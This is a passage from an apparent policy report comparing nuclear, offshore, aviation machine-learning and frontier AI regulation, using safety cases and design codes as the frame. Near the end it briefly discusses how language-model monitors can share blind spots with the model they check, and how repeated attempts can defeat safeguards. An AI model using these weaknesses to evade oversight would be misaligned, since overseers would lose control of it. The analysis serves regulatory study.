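Some critics thought the early drafts were too rigid to use. One draft wrote the numerical health objectives from the safety goals into the rule. The final version gives applicants more freedom but is less predictable, because a company may not learn what overall risk the NRC will accept until it asks. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wanted a risk measure clear enough to avoid this uncertainty. Its *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) also argues that such a measure can't show by itself that a plant is safe.

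A more basic objection is the lack of data. Water-cooled plants have operated for thousands of reactor-years, so analysts have good records of how often their pumps and valves fail. Lyman has argued that developers of other designs have too little experience to support their safety claims. In the worked example, a wrong estimate for one backup system can reverse the result. Defense in depth helps, but someone still has to judge whether the layers are independent and how much each one contributes.

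For these reactors, the NRC reviewer has more to do than under the GDC. The reviewer must decide whether the applicant found the right accidents, built a sound risk model and chose suitable criteria, and only then whether the design meets them. NRC guidance leaves even the choice of technical requirements for advanced reactors to case-by-case decisions. Applicants also have more to do early on. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* advises them to start their risk assessments and safety cases early, because delays could cancel out the time the rule is meant to save.

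### What carries over from one reactor to another

Applicants without a design code could still use much of what nuclear engineers already knew, because the physics of fission and of the heat that remains after shutdown does not depend on the coolant.

Engineers had also tried many of the ideas in test reactors. In 1986 operators at EBR-II, a sodium-cooled reactor, switched off the coolant pumps at full power with the automatic shutdown disabled. The core heated up and expanded, which slowed the chain reaction, and the reactor shut itself down without damage. Oak Ridge ran a molten salt reactor in the 1960s with a salt similar to the Hermes coolant. The Energy Department has spent years irradiating coated fuel particles and then heating them beyond the temperatures expected in an accident. Reviewers can check a computer model against measurements from such tests, but the tests alone do not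 establish that a new design is safe, as Oklo found.

For materials, Kairos could start from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for high-temperature reactors, which the NRC endorsed in 2023. The code covers how steel weakens under heat and load but not corrosion by molten salt, so Kairos had to plan its own corrosion tests.

Applicants and the NRC also agreed on radiation dose as the measure of harm, which gives them a single scale for accidents in very different reactors. Scientists still argue about the effects of small doses, but a rem counts the same whether it comes from a salt-cooled or a water-cooled reactor. The NRC could therefore judge Hermes, a kind of reactor nobody had built, against dose limits it already used for other reactors. Regulators of frontier AI have no similar unit for comparing a cyberattack with help in making a biological weapon.

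## British safety cases after Piper Alpha and the Nimrod crash

The NRC's Part 53 lets American reactor companies identify their own accidents and propose their own safety criteria. British companies have done something similar for much longer. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety case method to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. Other industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil in the 1990s and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

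### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, an explosion struck Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform operated by the American company Occidental. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing. When another pump stopped, they started the one with the missing valve, and flammable liquid escaped past the plate. The fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people.

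Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry. According to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1990), he found that the underlying causes were failures of communication and weak management control. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and nobody had properly prepared the crew for a major emergency. More of the men in the living quarters might have survived if someone had told them to get out any way they could.

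Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, and the authorities had prosecuted Occidental after a fatal accident in 1987 that also involved its system of work permits. But the inspectors had not paid enough attention to how the company managed safety. The platform had fire pumps, life rafts and a permit system, but that night the crew had left the pumps on manual control, the rafts would not inflate, and the night shift did not learn of the missing valve through the permit system.

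Most of the offshore rules dated from a 1971 law that Parliament passed after a drilling rig collapsed. Cullen thought the government's narrowly prescriptive approach had held back offshore safety by "many years", according to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition in Parliament, said there were only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. A larger inspectorate might have caught more problems under the old rules, so the disaster is not clear evidence against prescriptive regulation.

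Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The main one was that every operator should submit a safety case for each installation. He also wanted new regulations that mostly set goals, although he expected some detailed rules would still be necessary. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated most British workplaces.

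### What an operator has to show

The new regulations took effect in May 1993, and existing platforms had until November 1995 to comply. After that, nobody could legally operate a platform without a safety case that HSE had accepted. The operator had to show that it had found every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks, and reduced them as far as was reasonably practicable. It also had to show that its management system was adequate and that it had arranged audits independent of line management.

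Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, explains that "reasonably practicable" in British law lets a company weigh a risk against the time, trouble and cost of avoiding it, and stop reducing the risk when these are badly out of proportion to it. The company must prove that it has reached that point. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, puts figures on the test. HSE valued a life at £1 million and expected offshore companies to multiply that by at least six, because one accident can kill many people and the estimates are uncertain.

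Suppose a fire wall would cost £2 million and prevent an expected 0.5 deaths over a platform's life. That is £4 million per death prevented, so the operator should build it. If the wall would prevent only 0.2 deaths, the cost would be £10 million per death prevented, and the operator could argue against building it.

Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, also explains that offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate, whereas onshore chemical plants only had to give the regulator certain information. HSE thought it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then not decide whether to accept it. Some in the industry wanted no minimum standards for acceptance, with everything negotiable case by case. Cullen had argued for tough standards because he expected them to be one of the main pressures for improvement.

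By March 1995, HSE's reviewers had sent operators 13 notes on issues that had to be resolved before acceptance and 575 on issues that might prevent it, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In a sample of these notes, almost 45 percent concerned engineering, 40 percent hazard analysis and risk assessment, and only 15 percent management, which Cullen had considered the main weakness. Operators responded by installing or modifying equipment, looking harder for hazards and improving the fire protection of escape routes.

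### The codes inside a safety case

Under HSE's 2006 principles, an operator can justify an activity by showing that it follows established good practice, or that its risk is no higher than good practice would allow, rather than arguing every point from first principles. "Good practice" means standards that HSE recognizes as satisfying the law, which can include engineering codes and official guidance. HSE would not normally accept a lower standard. If an operator uses a risk calculation to avoid a measure that good practice calls for, it has to explain why in detail.

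Engineering codes are therefore the minimum, and the duty to reduce risk extends beyond them. Guidance for inspectors in a document from UKOPA (2025), an association of pipeline operators, also treats relevant good practice as the minimum.

The government also added regulations to support the safety case. According to Hansard (1996), it had made four new sets by March 1996, the last covering the design and construction of installations and wells. In HSE's survey, managers' most common worry about the new regime was that prescriptive rules were coming back, mainly through the supporting regulations on fire and explosion.

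The UKOPA guidance warns that good practice may not exist for some of the hazards that regulators control through safety cases. Where it doesn't, HSE expects the company to assess the risks systematically and show that its measures are appropriate. The company can still make a safety case, but the reviewer has less to compare it with.

### British nuclear licensing

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Britain. Each license carries 36 standard conditions, most of which require the company to have adequate arrangements for activities such as maintaining equipment, modifying the plant or preparing safety cases. The conditions specify almost nothing about what a reactor should contain. ONR can set hold points during construction and commissioning, and the company may not go past one without permission.

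ONR's inspectors judge the safety case against the agency's Safety Assessment Principles (current edition 2014), which are guidance for inspectors and do not bind companies. Some of the principles set numerical risk levels. For anyone living nearby, the risk of death from an accident at the site should not exceed 1 in 10,000 per year. If that risk is below 1 in a million per year, inspectors generally do not press for improvements. Between those figures, the company has to show that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, starting with "relevant good practice".

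Other principles overlap with much of the American General Design Criteria. One is a version of the single-failure criterion. Three more deal with codes. ONR expects equipment important to safety to follow the appropriate codes and standards. If none exists, the company should adapt the codes for similar equipment with similar importance to safety. If that is impossible, it can rely on experience, tests and analysis alone.

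British inspectors used such principles when they reviewed the EPR, the French reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point in England. In 2009 they objected that the computers that ran the plant were too closely connected to those that would shut it down in an emergency. French and Finnish regulators shared the concern. For the British version, the designers added a backup safety system that uses no software. No British regulation specifically required that system, but the inspectors could appeal to established principles of independence and diversity without having to prove that the original computers would fail.

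British nuclear inspectors have something close to a design code, although it has no legal force. Offshore inspectors have a looser equivalent in recognized standards and supporting regulations. In both industries, operators use the safety case mostly to explain how a particular plant applies existing engineering knowledge and how it deals with questions the codes leave open.

### The Nimrod safety case

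The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s. On September 2, 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after midair refueling, and all 14 people aboard died. Investigators concluded that leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe low in the fuselage. The crew could not get to the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system for putting it out.

The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared with the ministry's Nimrod team. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the crash for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

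The review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, found that BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". These included the fire hazard around the hot pipe (H73), which the engineers had identified in general terms but not properly assessed. BAE then gave the ministry the misleading impression that it had finished the work. After the review came out, BAE said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reported.

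Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. That record was weak evidence because it came largely from a younger fleet that flew less intensively, and because it included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to treat as normal.

The ministry had an independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, but the review found that QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. In a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the review calls it regrettable that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked "some intelligent questions". The people who flew and repaired the aircraft might have asked such questions, but they had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

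Haddon-Cave thought the problems went well beyond the Nimrod. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, listed a dozen faults common in military safety cases. Consultants who had perhaps never seen the equipment wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices. Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the content. When Cullen investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, a former railway inspector had similarly told him that auditors of railway safety cases tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

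Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method. He recommended that:

- the armed forces write and maintain their own safety cases, instead of outsourcing them to industry;
- the people who operate and maintain the equipment have a major role;
- the documents be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk;
- the name change to "risk case", so that nobody starts by assuming safety.

The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). It created an independent airworthiness regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. But the ministry considered and rejected "risk cases", according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

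### Critics and defenders

Nancy Leveson made the best-known criticism of safety cases in 2011. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. The Nimrod safety case fits this description well. She wanted engineers to try to show how a system could be unsafe instead.

Defenders of safety cases largely accept the danger but blame poor practice. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York advised Haddon-Cave's review that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should identify where it still needs work. Kelly also wanted one person to build the argument and another to attack it, and he thought the skill of attacking arguments was too often missing. Habli and colleagues, also at York, regard a safety case as a way of thinking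 about safety and agree that it can become a bureaucratic exercise when people don't treat it that way.

This advice is sensible, but if every failed safety case is treated as a badly made one, no accident can count as evidence against safety cases in general. A regulator also has to plan for companies that do the work badly.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, some people wanted the United States to copy the British offshore regime. The American law professor Rena Steinzor argued that the country's regulators did not have enough staff or money to check complicated safety cases, so companies would in effect approve themselves. The British experience partly supports her argument, because the government had to greatly expand its offshore inspectorate to make the new regime work.

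Alan Wassyng and colleagues, software engineers in Canada, objected in 2011 that every safety case has its own structure, which makes it hard for reviewers to compare cases or learn from experience what a good one looks like. For software, they preferred standards that specify in advance what evidence a developer must produce and how good it must be.

Defenders of safety cases answer that fixed standards fall behind when technology changes quickly, and that developers usually know best how to reach a safety goal. Feakins and colleagues criticize a proposal to turn arguments about frontier AI into hard standards, arguing that flexibility is the main reason to use a safety case. The York researchers have nevertheless published reusable argument patterns, which should make safety cases easier to compare. This would meet part of Wassyng's objection, though shared patterns still don't establish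 how much evidence is enough.

Diagrams do not solve the problem either. Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a chart that links each claim to the claims and evidence beneath it. A good chart can expose a missing step, but Haddon-Cave had seen charts several yards long, and he warned that complexity can give false comfort. The claim in the top box is usually that the system is safe, which encourages the author to make the rest of the chart support that conclusion.

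### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown convincingly that they do, as even Habli and colleagues, who favor the method, concede.

The most detailed study is HSE's 1995 evaluation of its own offshore regulations, which combined five smaller studies. One covered 13 safety cases with enough data to compare the risk before and after the operator's planned improvements. The expected number of deaths across these installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70 percent.

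That result is much weaker than it sounds. The figures were predictions from the companies' own risk assessments, in documents meant to win acceptance, and they assumed the companies would finish all the planned work. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the improvement, and the reduction across the other ten was only about 0.5 deaths a year. HSE also acknowledged that other laws, business decisions and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha had probably contributed.

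Researchers at Aberdeen University carried out the other main studies for HSE. They interviewed managers at 21 companies that had to write safety cases. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the rest gave the main credit to Cullen's report. The researchers also surveyed offshore workers at heliports and on flights, and 1,102 returned questionnaires. About 72 percent of these workers said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks, though the survey could not show whether that confidence was justified. Almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and few had helped to prepare one.

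The companies had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the regulations by the end of 1995. HSE's economists had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, but the savings companies could quantify were still small.

HSE reported in 2006 that offshore incidents had fallen, and the head of its offshore division believed that safety cases had played a significant part. But every British platform came under the regulations at about the same time, so there was no comparison group in British waters to test this.

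The record on disasters is even harder to interpret. No British platform has had an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. Suppose such accidents had happened once every 25 years on average, and the new regime changed nothing. The chance of avoiding one in the 33 years since the regulations took effect would still be

e^(−33/25) ≈ 0.27,

or about one in four. Regulators would need to wait several more decades before the absence of a disaster could say much by itself.

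### What the regulator needs

Because there is so little evidence about outcomes, the best guide is how the offshore reviews, which forced changes to platforms, differed from the Nimrod review, which missed an obvious hazard.

The offshore reviewers had the expertise and the time. Barrell reported that the government planned to raise the budget for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95. HSE's offshore division grew from about 100 people to 226 in its first year, including 108 inspectors, and aimed for a staff of about 400. HSE also told operators in advance how it would judge their cases. It still had trouble with some questions, such as how much risk calculation a drilling rig needed and what standard a gas detector should meet.

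HSE could also reject a safety case. Under the current law, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an operator must normally submit the safety case for a production platform at least six months before starting work and may not operate until the authorities accept it. The authorities can later order changes and, if the operator's revisions are inadequate, suspend the safety case, which shuts the platform down. The Nimrod process had no comparable controls. The aircraft was already in service, and the ministry that needed it was also the customer for the safety case.

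A safety case also has to be updated as the system changes. An offshore operator must review it thoroughly at least every five years and get approval for any important change. An independent verifier examines the equipment that prevents major accidents. British nuclear operators do a similar review about every ten years. Feakins and colleagues argue that work on a safety case should begin during design and continue until the system is retired. They reason that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions its engineers made, not merely because it did not crash in tests.

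Operators must by law follow the procedures in an accepted safety case. But HSE (2025) lists failure to do so, "particularly in late life", among the problems offshore, so inspectors have to check the installation as well as the document.

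## Machine learning in aircraft and the first design rules for it

British inspectors can compare much of a safety case with recognized engineering standards. No such standards existed for machine learning when manufacturers began asking to put it in aircraft, so regulators and engineers started writing some. They have mostly considered small neural networks that each do one job, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Frontier models use the same basic technology on a vastly larger scale.

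### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

The DO-178 software standard relies on tracing requirements to code. For example, if a landing aid must not mistake a road for a runway, a reviewer of a conventional program can find the lines that check for runway markings and judge whether they are correct. A neural network's code only multiplies and adds numbers. Its behavior comes from parameters set during training, and nobody can point to the ones that distinguish roads from runways. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, describes the links from requirement to implementation as "broken".

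The usual measure of thorough testing for conventional software, whether the tests have exercised every part of the code, also fails for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that a single test can give 100 percent coverage because every neuron takes part in every calculation.

The FAA expects its existing top-level rules, such as section 25.1309, to be adequate for networks that stay fixed after training, but applicants lack an accepted means of compliance.

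### What regulators and standards bodies have produced

EASA began with general guidance, publishing a concept paper on machine learning in 2021 and a broader one in March 2024. The papers are not binding, but by 2023 EASA was already applying its guidance to individual projects through special conditions.

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first rules on "AI trustworthiness", known as NPA 2025-07, partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation.

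Much of the engineering detail should come from a joint standard by two industry bodies, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their committee has worked on the subject since 2019. The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with a target of December 31.

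The FAA has started from individual products instead. It agrees with each applicant on how to show compliance and records the agreement in an "issue paper". It also thinks the joint standard concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the network they produce. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the finished network, including its accuracy, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in input, and then show that the network meets them. The 737 MAX gives some support to this view, since its software met Boeing's process requirements and was still dangerous.

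### Domain, data and learning assurance

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a network is supposed to work. For a camera-based landing aid, it might include paved runways at least 30 meters wide, daylight, and visibility of at least 5 kilometers. The developer then knows what examples to collect, and a reviewer can check whether they leave out any of those conditions.

Even a narrow domain with six conditions, each divided into ten bands, contains a million combinations. No developer will photograph runways in all of them, so someone has to decide which ones matter. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center complain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA makes the domain central but gives developers no further guidance on defining it.

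EASA requires the examples to represent the domain without critical gaps and to have correct labels. Developers keep separate sets for training, tuning and testing the network. They also record how they produced each version, so that an investigator can trace a fault to the data or the training run.

Learning assurance is EASA's term for the process of finding and correcting errors in training until the network meets its requirements, including on inputs it has not seen. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The draft joint standard uses a W. The first V covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained network. The second covers installing the network on aircraft equipment and testing it again, because an aircraft's processor may give slightly different results from the powerful computers used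 for training.

### Bounds on generalization

A network can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In 2021 EASA said the main challenge was guaranteeing good performance on unseen data (Aviation Today, 2021). In its guidance, EASA now asks for a generalization bound, a limit on how far performance in service could fall short of performance on the developer's data.

The simplest bound comes from testing. Suppose a finished network gets a fraction *e* of *n* new, independent examples wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, its true error rate is, with 95 percent confidence, no more than

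*e* + √(ln 20 ÷ 2*n*).

With 100,000 examples, the second term is about 0.4 percentage points. If the network makes no errors, the formula for failure-free testing gives a much tighter limit of 3/*n*, or 3 in 100,000.

This works for a network of any size, but only if the test examples are independent and resemble the inputs the network will receive in service. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so 100,000 frames from 50 landings may provide little more evidence than 50 independent examples. If every landing took place in summer, the bound does not apply to landings in snow.

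A developer could also try to calculate a bound from the training data. That bound has to allow for all the networks that training might have produced, because one of them could fit the examples by luck. If a network has *k* parameters of 32 bits each, there are up to 2^(32*k*) possibilities, and the second term becomes

√((32*k* ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 2*n*).

For a small network with 13,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, this margin is about 120 percentage points, which is useless. Even with 100 million examples, it would be almost 4 points. Tighter bounds exist, but they are usually still far too loose for aviation, so most of the evidence has to come from testing.

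### Explanations, monitors and human authority

EASA asks for two kinds of explainability. Engineers need to understand a network well enough to find its faults, and pilots need to understand an output well enough to decide whether to use it. For a camera system, a developer might produce a heat map showing which parts of an image most affected the result. The map can reveal that a network relied on a parked truck instead of the runway, but a good map for one image does not prove that the map for the next image will be as good. Where nobody can fully explain a network, EASA expects other safety measures to compensate. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

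One such measure is a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks the network during operation. It can reject an image from outside the design domain, or compare the output with a simpler calculation and switch to a backup. If a network gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one case in 100, dangerous advice gets through once in 100,000 hours. This assumes the monitor catches the network's dangerous errors at least as reliably in operation as it did in testing. A review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concluded that monitors, formal proofs and architectural restrictions each meet only some certification objectives, and that no single method is enough at every level of risk.

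EASA also classifies systems by how much authority people keep. EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information, with no link to a decision | Do not deal with it directly |
| 1 | Helps with information or decisions | Decide and act |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Work with it and oversee it |
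| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Intervene little or not at all in real time |

AIN (2024) reported that a camera-based landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean falls within Level 1. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

### Two small networks

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, used a neural network for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins deliberately chose a function at software level D, where the risk is low because a pilot can ignore a bad recommendation.

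Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its design domain, an account of the data and training, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The two then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, present this as proof that existing procedures can handle a neural network. They report no formal proof of the network's behavior. The case does show that the procedures can handle a network in an advisory tool, but it offers little evidence about how to approve a network whose errors could kill people.

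ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters between two aircraft and stored the results in a table of about 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and outputs one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

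In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University tried to prove that these networks behaved properly. Each network has 300 internal neurons, each of which either passes on a signal or outputs zero. Once it is fixed which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can check. There are up to 2^300 such patterns, too many to check one at a time, so the researchers wrote a program that rules out large groups together.

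The researchers specified ten properties. One was that a network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. The program proved this for all 42 networks the researchers checked. The proof covers every possible input in those ranges, which testing could never do. The program found an input that violated another property, and it ran out of time on a third.

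The proofs did not show that ACAS Xu prevents collisions. They covered individual outputs, while a real encounter involves a series of them, and its outcome depends on sensor errors, how quickly the drone turns and what the other aircraft does. The proofs also covered only the properties someone had thought to specify.

Engineers checking either system could look up or calculate a reference answer for a test case, because a conventional algorithm or table already existed for the same job. A landing aid has no such reference, although surveyors can measure where the runway is.

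### What the rules leave out

The first edition of the joint standard will apply only to networks that learn from labeled examples before installation and then stay fixed. The FAA calls these "learned" AI and uses "learning" AI for systems that keep changing in service. Approving one version of a learning system gives little assurance about the next, so the FAA treats such systems as a research problem and suggests they may need repeated certification.

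The standard also goes no higher than level C, for software whose failure would have major but not hazardous consequences. EASA likewise said it would not at first accept machine learning at the two highest levels, A and B. Under these limits, a network could not be responsible for a function whose failure might crash an airliner. But the limits depend on someone rating the severity of the failure correctly, which Boeing did not do for MCAS.

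NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it postpones generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. The joint committee does not expect to finish its own study of reinforcement learning until June 2027.

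Several of these exclusions apply to frontier models. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, and the models generate text instead of choosing among a few answers. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists language models as an example of "hybrid AI", another category that the proposal postpones. EASA held a research session on language models in September 2026.

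### The same requirements for a language model

Regulators could widen the scope of the rules, so the more important issue is whether the technical requirements would still work. Some would, at least in part:

| Requirement | For a general-purpose language model |
|---|---|
| Fixed version and training records | Survives |
| Check that the installed model matches the tested one | Survives |
| Operational design domain | Fails, unless the product does one narrow job |
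| Complete and representative data | Fails with the domain |
| Generalization bound | Survives only for a fixed task with typical users |
| Formal proof | Fails for the properties that matter most |
| Explainability | Survives in part |
| Run-time monitor | Survives in part |
| Level of human authority | Survives for a product, not for the model |

The record-keeping requirements can also apply to frontier AI because they do not depend on what the model is for. A developer can freeze a version, keep a record of its training and check that customers get the version it tested. A model with fixed parameters may still behave differently when it is given new documents or tools, so the record has to include those too.

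The design domain is the most serious loss. EASA suggests that regulators first ask what task a system will support and what nobody should use it for. A general-purpose model has no single task, and people find new uses for it after its release. A developer could declare the domain to be "any text", but no set of data could cover that domain, and a reviewer could not identify a gap.

Generalization bounds have a related weakness against deliberate misuse. A developer can test a model on 10,000 medical questions and calculate a bound for users who ask similar ones, but someone trying to misuse the model will look for the rare inputs that defeat its safeguards. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a program that makes a million independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

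Size is one obstacle to formal proof, since each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and a frontier model may have a trillion. Better methods might partly overcome this. Expressing the rule in mathematics is a harder obstacle. "Never advise clear of conflict here" can be written as inequalities between numbers, but nobody knows how to write "never help someone make a weapon" that way.

A language model can easily generate reasons for an answer in plain English, but those reasons are also generated text and may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Researchers can trace parts of that calculation, which may help engineers find faults, but they can't yet explain a whole model this way.

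Monitors are more promising because they can block some dangerous answers, and refusing to reply is usually a safe fallback, whereas an airplane in flight cannot stop. But judging whether a paragraph is dangerous is much harder than checking an altitude. The monitor is often another language model, which may miss the same things as the model it checks, like two channels that run the same faulty software.

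The levels of authority apply to products rather than to the models inside them. The same model could summarize weather reports for a pilot at Level 1 or run a company's computers unattended at Level 3. A regulator could classify each product, but a license for the model would have to cover both uses.

A language model limited to a narrow task could meet many of the design rules that a general model does not. An airline might use one only to summarize maintenance reports, define the kinds of report it will receive, and test it on a representative sample. EASA also suggests that a software tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, so engineers could use a language model to draft a test plan under existing procedures.

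This would not help a regulator decide whether a developer may release the underlying model. Aviation's rules are meant to ensure that a component does its intended job, so the danger they address is a wrong answer. A language model that gives a criminal accurate instructions for making a poison has answered correctly, so even a very low error rate would not rule out such harm.

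## What frontier AI laws require, and why they contain no design criteria

Frontier AI laws deal with the poison example more directly than aviation rules do, because they start from the harm a model could cause instead of the job it is meant to do. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are in force as of December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's most demanding duties begin in 2028. The four laws specify which documents to write, what to test for and whom to notify, but contain very little about how to build the model.

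### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The threshold determines only which models the rules cover.

The Act, as quoted in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires the developer to test such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

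Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A developer may show compliance in another way, much as an airplane manufacturer may propose its own means of compliance.

The part of the Code on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each company to write a framework for judging its models. The framework must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and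 forecasts when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached.

The company then tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable under criteria it sets itself. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, point out that it must at least set these criteria in advance, so it cannot simply relax them when a release is due. It can still revise the framework if it records how and why.

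By the time the company releases a model, it must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most tests.

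The report is close to a safety case, but the AI Office only has to receive it, whereas British authorities must accept an oil platform's safety case before the platform can operate. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one first. The Commission's strongest powers apply afterward. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

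Using these powers well takes expert staff. The people who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Britain's offshore safety division had 226 after its first year, and it reviewed a technology that engineers understood much better than they understand frontier AI.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights (parameters). The law sets no minimum for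 any of these subjects.

The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

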